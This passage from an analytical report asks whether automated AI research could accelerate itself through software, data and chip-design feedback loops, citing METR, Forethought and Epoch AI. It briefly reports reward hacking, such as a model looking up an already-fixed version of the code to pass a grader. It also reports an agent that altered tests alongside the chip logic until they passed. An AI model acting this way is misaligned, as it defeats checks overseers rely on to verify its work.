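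Real scale-dependent advances are less extreme, because researchers can compare trends instead of single results. Gundlach and colleagues could see that the Transformer's advantage was growing even in tiny models. But a small error in a trend grows with extrapolation. If the estimated exponent is off by 0.05, the predicted gain after a millionfold increase in compute is off by a factor of two. An error that size would hardly matter for the Transformer, but it would hide most of the smaller improvements in the study.

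### Estimating s from past advances

Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of s for individual advances. Suppose a trial of some fixed ability remains informative. If an advance cuts the compute needed for that trial by a factor of g and the compute needed for the largest training run by a factor of G, then s is ln g / ln G.

| Advance | Gain in a small trial | Gain in a large run | Implied s |
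|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, easy target | 7.9 | 77 (2017 budget) | 0.48 |
| LSTM to Transformer, harder target | 29 | 77 (2017 budget) | 0.78 |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | About 1 | 3.7 (2023 budget) | About 0 |
| Smaller changes after 2017 | Same as in a large run | Same as in a small trial | 1 |

The threshold of 0.72 falls within the range for the Transformer. Advances that help at every size would pass it most easily, but they contributed only a small part of the total gain. The calculation also favors the optimistic case because it assumes that trials can stay informative without using more capable models.

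In Barnett's data, the compute used for each new advance grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding advances that needed almost none. The training compute of notable models grew faster, at about 4.1-fold a year. Published experiments therefore became smaller relative to the largest runs, which contradicts the strictest version of the near-frontier objection.

Trials did not shrink fast enough relative to notable models to suggest a high s. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the effective compute of a typical trial grew 7.6-fold a year and that of a notable model grew 12.3-fold. This gives a θ of about 0.8 and an s of about 0.2. At that s, with Chan and colleagues' average returns, the growth rate would fall by roughly 40% with each doubling of efficiency once compute was the limiting input.

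But researchers may have used bigger trials only because they had more chips. If trials of constant size would have worked just as well, the same calculation gives an s of 0.56. An s of 0.72 would require the compute needed per trial to have fallen by about a third every year. These numbers assume that better algorithms and more compute increase the necessary trial size equally, which nobody has tested.

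AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could do better than this. Barnett expects that scarcity would lead researchers to run smaller experiments, stop poor ones sooner and look for different kinds of advance. His data also cover only the main stage of training. Later stages have generally used much less compute, so experiments on them may need less too, though that could change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

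### What AI systems have achieved

So far, AI systems have had most success with improvements that a program can test quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. The company reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the step in which a Transformer relates different parts of a text to each other, by up to 32.5%. METR warns that public reports of this kind favour successes, which makes it hard to judge how often such systems help.

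Anthropic gives each of its new models the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It can rewrite the code, time it and try again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

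The change from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that models have become better at this kind of work, but much weaker evidence of how many more experiments Anthropic could run on its own chips. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved and does not represent a speed-up of real training. Code that laboratories use every day has usually had most of its obvious inefficiencies removed.

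### The NanoGPT study

The METR experiment mentioned earlier is closer to that situation. AI agents tried to speed up a training run that people had already improved many times in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 33-fold speed-up. An AI system produced at least one of them. METR roughly estimates that the whole effort took 1,650 hours of human work, worth about $250,000.

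METR tested six AI models, starting from the 78th record. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days for its own running costs and experiments, with access to 32 chips. METR then reran the models' solutions to check which gains were real. The apparent progress from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was statistical noise. The largest gains were about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% from GPT-5.5, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

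METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. Assuming that each 1% of speed-up costs $2,500 in human labour, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if human improvements cost $1,000 per 1%, and rises to $14,400 if they cost $10,000.

The agents also spent heavily on compute, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. One human contributor spent only about $3,000 on computing across 18 records, or roughly $170 per record. At the full budget, an agent would have spent 20 to 50 times as much on experiments for each comparable contribution. METR blames its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to many chips, and expects a better one to cut the cost considerably without raising the maximum speed-up much. One of the two interviewees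 told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and the human contributor worked mostly on a single chip.

That supports the view that good thinking can save a great deal of compute, at least on a small model that trains in less than two minutes. It doesn't show that the savings would keep growing. As improvements get smaller, they also become harder to tell apart from noise. An effect half as large takes about four times as many runs to detect with the same confidence, which partly offsets the compute saved on each run.

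### Apple-picking and diminishing returns

Even if an agent can beat a person with a budget of $1,000, running it ten times may not give a laboratory ten times the benefit. In the apple-picking model, which Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty proposed in 2026, agents can find only some kinds of improvement, as if they could reach only the lower branches of a tree. They pick those apples quickly and cheaply, then find almost nothing more, while people continue to reach the higher branches.

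The model predicts that agents should do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. It also predicts that an agent's success should depend on how much work other agents have already done on the problem, because they will have found the same easy improvements. METR's results broadly fit the first prediction. The newer AI models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each further gain of the same size took about twice the spending.

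This is a problem for a laboratory that suddenly gains a million identical researchers. If one of them could eventually find improvements worth 1.5%, adding the other 999,999 would mostly help find the same improvements sooner. Better algorithms would let the laboratory run more copies on its chips, but Cunningham and colleagues take the NanoGPT results as a sign that this part of the feedback loop is currently weak. A more capable generation of models would help more than extra copies, because it could find improvements that current models can't. The difference between GPT-5, which found nothing, and GPT-5.5 suggests that this ability has been growing.

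It may have grown again since. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* (2026) notes that METR's study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than Opus 4.8 and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. Both changes would probably make its research cheaper, but only a new test could show whether it finds better ideas.

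The quality of those ideas matters for s as well as for speed. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to adopt, and he particularly praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data. But he described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Muon, by contrast, came from the same small contest and went on to help train much larger models. To test whether AIs can make discoveries like that, a laboratory could let them choose changes using only small trials, then check how many still help in a run a thousand times larger.

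## Can AI systems produce the training data they lack?

A model needs training data however little the training run costs. In pretraining, it learns from trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the internet, and the supply of new text is growing too slowly to keep up with demand. It then learns to imitate demonstrations by people who are good at a task. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A laboratory may have plenty of finished spreadsheets but hardly any records of how someone built one.

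Each reinforcement learning task needs a prompt, a grader that scores the model's attempts, and usually an environment, which is the software the model acts in, such as a copy of a shopping website. For a January 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments. Several said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000.

A laboratory also keeps needing harder tasks as its models improve, because training works by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the task. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

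A shortage of data could also delay the arrival of automated researchers. Forethought considers this plausible because the internet contains a lot of code but few examples of good research taste. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't transfer well, a laboratory might have to build tasks for most parts of the research process.

### Better data or better learning?

How much a data shortage would hold back automated researchers depends partly on where past efficiency gains came from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. They fitted a formula to about 230 language models in which a model's error depends on its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. To represent progress, they let each token count for more every year:

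effective data = D · e^(gt)

where D is the number of tokens, t is time in years and g is the rate of progress. A similar term lets each parameter count for more. They attributed 81% of the improvement from a simple 2012 network to GPT-3 to larger models and datasets, 17% to getting more from the same amount of data and only 2% to getting more from the same number of parameters. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck.

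In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the tests that developers use. He argues mainly from experience and says he has no very detailed evidence.

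These claims are compatible. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their method whether models learned more from the same text or learned from better text, since both raise effective data. The overall rate is also uncertain. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months in the published version.

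Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind with public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while switching to the newer design reduced it 3.7-fold. Because these gains overlap, making both changes reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Better text accounts for between about half and nine-tenths of the combined gain, measured in doublings, depending on which change is counted first.

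The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a quarter of Barnett's estimate for all the experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper. Large models may have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm, so careful filtering could matter less for them. The experiment also didn't cover synthetic data or anything after pretraining.

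Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, has since moved towards Millidge's position. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he says most software progress might be due to better data. He estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts that their designs differ enough to explain it. But he isn't sure the data explanation is right either, because some studies still find very fast progress when they try to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' output.

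Automated researchers might be able to continue past gains with existing text if those gains came from better learning. If the gains came from better text, the researchers would need to keep improving the data, and a fixed collection can be filtered only so far. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering is probably a one-time boost, though automated researchers could get that boost very quickly. Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements to datasets are the kind they could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Once filtering stopped helping, they would have to create new data.

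### How a model makes its own practice tasks

One simple way for a model to produce training data is to write a problem and a program that checks answers to it. The model then attempts the problem many times, and the program rejects the wrong answers. The correct attempts can become training examples, or the program's scores can guide reinforcement learning. This can teach a model to solve problems it usually gets wrong, because many answers, such as a completed sudoku, are easier to check than to find. *ReSyn* (2026) uses this method for reasoning puzzles. Checking answers with code worked better than training on solutions written by a model, and gave a 14% relative improvement.

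Practice environments are more difficult to generate, because a website can look convincing when nobody could complete a purchase on it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites and found an average of 12.4 defects in each, such as broken links, contradictory information and missing buttons. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. They then repaired the sites before training agents on them:

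1. A language model writes the pages, links, database records and tasks.
2. A program checks that every page is reachable, every link works and the pages match the database.
3. Further checks look for implausible content, contradictions between pages and tasks that lack a necessary step.
4. The system repairs the defects, starting with those that cause others, and checks the site again. It stops when no critical defects remain and every task has a sequence of actions that completes it.
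5. An agent practises on the site and earns rewards when the database shows progress towards the goal.

After the repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were possible. Agents trained on the repaired sites performed better, including on established tests that use other websites. The agents were small, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training a frontier model.

Other researchers catch impossible tasks earlier. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes a program that carries out each proposed task. If the program works, the task is possible, and the program's result gives the grader the correct answer. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that generated 1,000 environments and sent error messages back to the model whenever its code failed to run. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers Scale-SWE,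 in which separate AI agents build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem.

AI systems can therefore already produce environments in large numbers, but making the tasks difficult in a useful way is harder. According to *AutoGym* (2026), when a model writes a task in a single pass, the difficulty is often "largely cosmetic" because the wording is convoluted but a model of similar ability can solve the problem. *AutoGym* proposes adjusting the difficulty automatically as the model improves.

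Reinforcement learning would still be expensive if tasks cost less, because laboratories also spend heavily on compute. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that laboratories spend about $2,400 on compute for each task. Adding $200 to $2,000 for the task itself brings the total to $2,600 to $4,400. Even if AI systems wrote every task for free, the $2,400 would remain, so laboratories with enough tasks could soon run short of compute. Poor tasks would make that shortage worse. If only 48.6% of tasks were possible and a laboratory spent the same amount on each, it would spend about $4,900 on compute per usable task.

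### Why unchecked output makes models worse

A model that learns from its own unchecked output tends to deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. One cause is that the next model learns the first model's mistakes as if they were facts. Another is that rare material disappears. If a fact appears in one of every thousand documents that a model writes, a new collection of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that collection can't learn it.

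Keeping human writing in the training data helps preserve rare material. Forethought notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that includes some human data. To deal with mistakes, developers need to check the output before training on it. How well this works depends on the check and the difficulty of the task. The next table uses illustrative arithmetic to show what share of the resulting training data is correct when the check accepts 95% of correct answers.

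| Model's success rate | No check | Check accepts 5% of wrong answers | Check accepts 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 28% | 95% |

A check that accepts one in twenty wrong answers works well on easy tasks. But on tasks the model rarely solves, which are the ones it most needs to learn, most of the answers the check accepts as training examples are wrong.

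Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because it rewards any behaviour that gets past the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named such reward hacking as a top concern. A model asked to fix a bug might, for example, look up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. AI systems could do much of that work, but a laboratory would still need an independent way to tell whether a high score meant success.

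### What a machine can check

Mathematics and code have the best checks. A computer can compare an answer with a known result, verify a formal proof line by line or run a program against a set of tests. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many programs may pass the same tests while some are much better designed than others.

Other work has to be judged by its results in the real world. A chemist may have to run an experiment to find out whether a proposed reaction works. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail. A choice of research direction is hard to judge even afterwards, because nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced.

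Adding researchers gives a laboratory more feedback of this kind, but doesn't make it arrive sooner. If a project takes a year, running a thousand at once produces a thousand results, but the next round of learning still has to wait a year to use them. In Ord's terms, the wait lengthens the generation time for any skill that depends on such results. A laboratory could instead train a model to predict outcomes from early signs, but it would have to check some predictions against real outcomes to know whether to trust them.

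AI research includes both kinds of work, such as writing faster kernels and designing new architectures. Forethought is optimistic about the harder tasks because AI companies have full access to the setting where their automated researchers work. The companies can study each failure, write tests for the missing skill and build tasks to practice it. This should help most with skills whose results appear quickly.

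### Going beyond the best human examples

Much of today's best data comes from human skill. Companies pay experts for demonstrations and build tasks from software that people have already written. Forethought describes a rough human-quality ceiling, the best data that a laboratory could easily derive from human experts and their work. Improving data up to that ceiling mostly means collecting or selecting existing material. To go beyond it, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, which uses scarce compute. For instance, a model can think about a problem for much longer than usual, and the next model can then be trained to reach the same answer quickly.

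Forethought expects this to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because the extra difficulty should be about the same at every step. For example, if three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still speeds up.

The conclusion depends on the extra difficulty staying constant. If the first step were unaffected, the second took 50% longer and the third took 125% longer, all three steps would last 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. This could happen if results became harder to check as AI systems moved further beyond human work. Forethought argues that it is easier to set a difficult problem and verify the answer than to solve it, which is often true in mathematics and programming but less clearly true in other fields.

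New methods would also lack training data. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If AI researchers invented a replacement, the next model would have little material about it to train on, and might be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. AI systems could make up for the missing data by writing a large and varied set of examples, or by finding ways to learn from fewer of them.

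Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. If data has already been approaching the human-quality ceiling in many areas and software progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small, but Forethought says only that this is plausible.

### Faster AI research, slower progress elsewhere

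Data shortages might have little effect on AI research but still hold back most other uses of AI. The feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, not the broad ones that matter to the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition with two parts for broad capabilities to accelerate as well. Let F be the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement, dA/dt, rises when algorithmic efficiency A rises by 1%, counting every feedback. Algorithmic progress accelerates if F is greater than 1. Let q be the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when A rises by 1%, and let h be the percentage by which q itself changes. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

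F + h > 1

If better algorithms help less and less with broad work because the data for that work is missing, h is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that F is 1.3 and h is −0.5. By the time A has risen 32-fold, algorithmic efficiency is growing 2.8 times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing at half their initial rate. A laboratory could then see an explosion in its own research while the systems it sold improved more slowly every year.

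Forethought thinks the gap would soon close. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind method, can train a network to play either game. The Transformer was developed for text but also works for images and sound. So automated researchers might use mathematics and programming to develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, then apply it to ordinary jobs. But chess and Go have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about learning from slow or ambiguous feedback.

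Past progress doesn't show how close such a method is. Forethought says it is unclear how much language models have improved at learning from limited data, and Ho and colleagues could not separate improvements in learning from the effects of better training text. Millidge takes the heavy spending on expert demonstrations and custom environments as a sign that today's systems still lack something essential about learning, and he now expects advanced AI somewhat later than he did before.

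Even a method that learned as efficiently as people do would need examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share the recordings with a supplier that also serves their competitors, though they could agree to a version of the AI that only they may use. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Four months of recordings would contain plenty of examples of routine work, but they could not follow a decision from beginning to end if its results took more than four months to appear.

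## Can AI research speed up chip design and production?

An AI company that could get no more out of its existing chips would need better chips, or more of them. AI systems could do much of the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips, which can't be used without memory, a data centre and electricity.

### From an idea to a working data centre

Engineers first design the chip's architecture, which sets out its calculating units, its memory and how data moves between them. They then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. During verification, they look for errors in that code, largely by simulating the circuit on other computers. Software then lays out the chip by arranging standard cells (small ready-made circuits) and wiring them together so that every signal arrives on time.

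The finished layout goes to a factory, which uses patterned masks to print the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Another plant cuts up the wafers and packages each processor with stacks of fast memory. If the first chips contain a fault that the simulations missed, the designers may have to correct it, pay for new masks and send the design through the factory again. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs chips, calls this the worst case in a process that is already extremely slow and expensive.

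| Stage | Typical time now | What more cognitive labour could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Months | Most of it |
| Specification to verified code | 4 to 6 months | Most of it, apart from simulation time |
| Layout and final checks | Months | The number of attempts, more than the length of each |
| Manufacture of a batch | 3 to 5 months | Little |
| Packaging and testing | Several weeks | Little |
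| Making as many AI chips as already exist | About a year | Little, without more factories |
| New data centre and its power supply | One to several years | Planning, but not construction |
| New chip factory | Years | Planning, but not construction |

The design-software company Synopsys uses the figure for verified code as a baseline, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). The figure for matching the existing stock comes from Davidson and colleagues, who base it on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips having doubled about every 12 months. The other figures are rough industry norms and vary a lot.

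Manufacturing time limits how much time faster design can save. Suppose design takes 14 months, with three for architecture, five for writing and verifying code, and six for layout. Manufacturing then takes six months for a prototype and another six for the finished product, bringing the total to 26 months. If AI made all the design work ten times faster, the total would fall to 13.4 months, making the whole process almost twice as fast. Even with instant design, manufacturing would still take 12 months.

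A better design also takes time to spread through the stock of chips. If the number of chips doubles every year and all new ones use the new design, chips with the new design make up about 16% of the stock after three months and half of it after a year. If each is twice as fast as an old chip, total computing power is then 16% and 50% higher than it would have been with the old design. A company could benefit sooner by using the new chips for its largest training runs first.

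### What AI has done in chip design

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed example. It places the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, a step engineers call macro placement. Google trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding arrangements with short wires and little congestion. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who helped develop the method, say that it produces superhuman layouts and that Alphabet has used it in its most advanced chips.

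Markov (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *The False Dawn*. He drew on two separate evaluations and found that Google's AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, an older technique that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. It was also slower. Goldie and colleagues reply that the critics did not run the method as published, and in particular that they left out the pre-training that lets it learn from earlier designs.

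Google's use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they beat the best alternative. Patrick Madden, one of the critics, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the dispute by running public benchmarks itself. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) provides such benchmarks, with designs for modern manufacturing processes and a stronger version of simulated annealing to compare against. Even if Google is right, AlphaChip improves only macro placement, which is one step in the layout stage.

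AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that also sped up training kernels, has had a smaller but less disputed success. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it rewrote the code for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. The new version passed correctness checks, and Google put it into a forthcoming chip. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips. We can't infer much from either achievement about the length of the whole design process, because a chip with a better circuit can take just as long to finish.

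Nvidia reports a much larger saving of labour. When it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, which used to take eight engineers about ten months. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says a reinforcement learning system now does the job overnight on a single chip. He also says AI has found circuits 20% to 30% better than human designs. However, NVIDIA's *Silicon Express Lanes*, an earlier company post, already described the system, NVCell, as cutting months of work by ten people to a couple of days. Most of that gain therefore came before today's AI agents, and people were still needed elsewhere in the process. Dally says Nvidia is still a long way from having AI design chips without human input.

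### Agents that design whole processors

In 2026, several groups had AI agents design small but complete processors. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. Within 12 hours it had written, tested and debugged the code and produced a layout ready for manufacture. The processor performs about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. According to *Design Conductor 2.0*, the first version of the agent reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. Its successor took 80 hours to design a chip for running AI models.

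*ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that designed a small but complete system on a chip from a written specification, with no human help after the start. When tests of the chip's input and output pins kept failing, the agent changed the start-up program, the tests and the processor's logic until the tests passed. The layout has 224,181 standard cells, and the usual software checks found no violations of the manufacturing rules. At about ten transistors per cell, the chip would have some two million transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

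A layout that passes its checks may still have faults that appear only in a working chip. Engineers can find them sooner by loading the design onto an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can behave like a processor nobody has manufactured yet. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and revised a processor's code and used measurements from an FPGA to decide what to try next. A person still set the goals, suggested techniques such as running several instructions at once, and approved the work.

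The companies that sell chip-design software work on designs of commercial size. The speed-ups they and their customers reported in 2026, as collected by Tom's Hardware, vary enormously:

| Company | Reported gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times | Time to check circuit code, compared with its own older tools |
| Cadence | Over 40 times | One round of checking, cut from five weeks to under a day |
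| Synopsys | 2 times, and up to 5 in select cases | The whole path from specification to verified code |
| Empyrean | 4 times | One layout task, cut from four weeks to one |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing circuit code |

None of these figures comes from an independent test. The two largest are for checking code, while the gain for the whole path from specification to verified code is much smaller. These results can all be true, because if one task takes up half of a stage's time, making it 40 times faster makes the stage only about twice as fast.

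Layout is harder to speed up because one run of the software can take days or weeks, and an agent has to wait for the result before it knows whether its last change helped. Layout also has no simple pass-or-fail test, because it involves trade-offs between speed, area and power. People still give the important approvals. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that Synopsys expects to make generally available by the end of 2026, but a Synopsys executive told Tom's Hardware that people would still control the crucial checkpoints.

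Chip design is also short of computing power. Thousands of engineers at Nvidia use billions of hours of computing a year to test their designs, according to Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026). Adding AI engineers would increase the demand for tests. Much of this work runs on ordinary processors, so it competes less directly with AI experiments for chips. NVIDIA (2026) says it already uses its own processors to design the next generation, which is a small hardware feedback loop.

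### Memory, electricity and lithography machines

Faster design would not by itself produce more chips. In 2026, AI companies are competing for supplies that take much longer to expand.

- **Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their 2026 supply before the year began. Making much more of it requires new factory space, which takes years to build.
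- **Electricity.** A large data centre in the United States can wait several years for a connection to the grid. Some companies generate their own power instead, but makers of large gas turbines also have long waiting lists.
- **Lithography machines.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest details of advanced chips. It ships a few dozen a year, and its customers then have to install them.

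Better chips could relieve some of these shortages without any new factory. A chip that does twice as many calculations per joule doubles what a data centre can do with the same electricity. But the next shortage limits the gain. Suppose a company can obtain 100 processors, but only enough memory for 80 and enough electricity for 60, so it can run 60. If a new design halves the electricity each processor needs, the company has enough electricity for 120 but can run only 80, because it has no memory for the rest. Its computing power rises by a third instead of doubling. The designers would then have to find a way to use less memory.

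Software can also recover unused capacity in existing data centres. Google DeepMind says that a scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This required no new equipment, but scheduling can only recover capacity that isn't already in use.

AI researchers could also try to improve the manufacturing equipment, but this is slower than changing a chip's design. Davidson and colleagues point out that a factory can often start printing a new design without delay, while an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML builds the new machines and factories install them. They also expect chip research to be harder to automate than AI research, because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices outside the AI companies, the tasks are more varied, and some experiments have to be physical.

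### How far each loop could go

If AI systems did overcome these delays, physical limits would determine how far they could go. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate those limits in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

For software, they estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched a person. They think better data and better algorithms than the brain's could multiply efficiency by another 10⁴ to 10¹². The total gain would then be between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³.

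Davidson and colleagues measure chip technology by the energy each calculation needs. Today's chips do about 10¹³ operations per joule, and they cite an estimate that present technology could improve about 200-fold. Landauer's limit, a law of physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If an operation involves ten erasures, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times better than today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might be even more efficient.

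The limit on chip production is the supply of energy. AI chips use roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow a 300,000-fold increase in the energy available to AI chips. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would allow about a billion times more.

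| Loop | Room for improvement | Weakest step in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹³ | How far learning could surpass the brain's |
| Chip technology | About 10⁶ | Everything beyond the first factor of 200 needs a new kind of technology |
| Chip production | About 10⁵ on Earth | Only the first factor of 100 is possible without more electricity |

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Its range spans eight orders of magnitude, more than the entire estimate for chip technology. Even its lower end would allow a great deal of progress. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a factor of 10⁹ equals nine years of progress, and the software and chip figures together equal about 19 years.

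These limits do not show whether progress would accelerate before reaching them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The slower loops get higher estimates because their returns to research look higher. Davidson and colleagues cite historical data in which each doubling of all inputs to hardware research led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Their comparable figure for software is 1.2 doublings for each doubling of cognitive labour. The hardware figure would be lower if it counted only cognitive labour, because that research also used laboratories and equipment.

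Both figures may also be poor guides to what millions of AI researchers could achieve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard assumption that every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion. Research can be split into only so many useful tasks at once. Epoch AI still expects automation to cause a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

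### How two weak loops can accelerate together

Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together if each speeds up the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens in an economy with several kinds of research. A case with only two, software and chips, shows the principle, using illustrative numbers.

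| | Effect of doubling software | Effect of doubling chip technology |
|---|---|---|
| On software research | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| On chip research | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first 0.6 means that the extra research effort from a doubling of software makes up for 60% of the added difficulty of the next doubling. Software progress alone would therefore slow down, and so would progress in chip technology alone.

If both technologies double together, software research gets a further 50% from better chips, for a total of 110%, so the next doubling comes slightly sooner than the last. Chip research speeds up in the same way. The table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is 1.1. Progress keeps accelerating when this value is above 1.

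Suppose that β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is 1 in both fields. With the software loop alone, the growth rate falls by 24% with each doubling, but with both loops it rises by 7%. If software and chips each begin by doubling once a year, the model reaches infinity after about 14 years. With a dominant eigenvalue of 1.5, it would take about three years.

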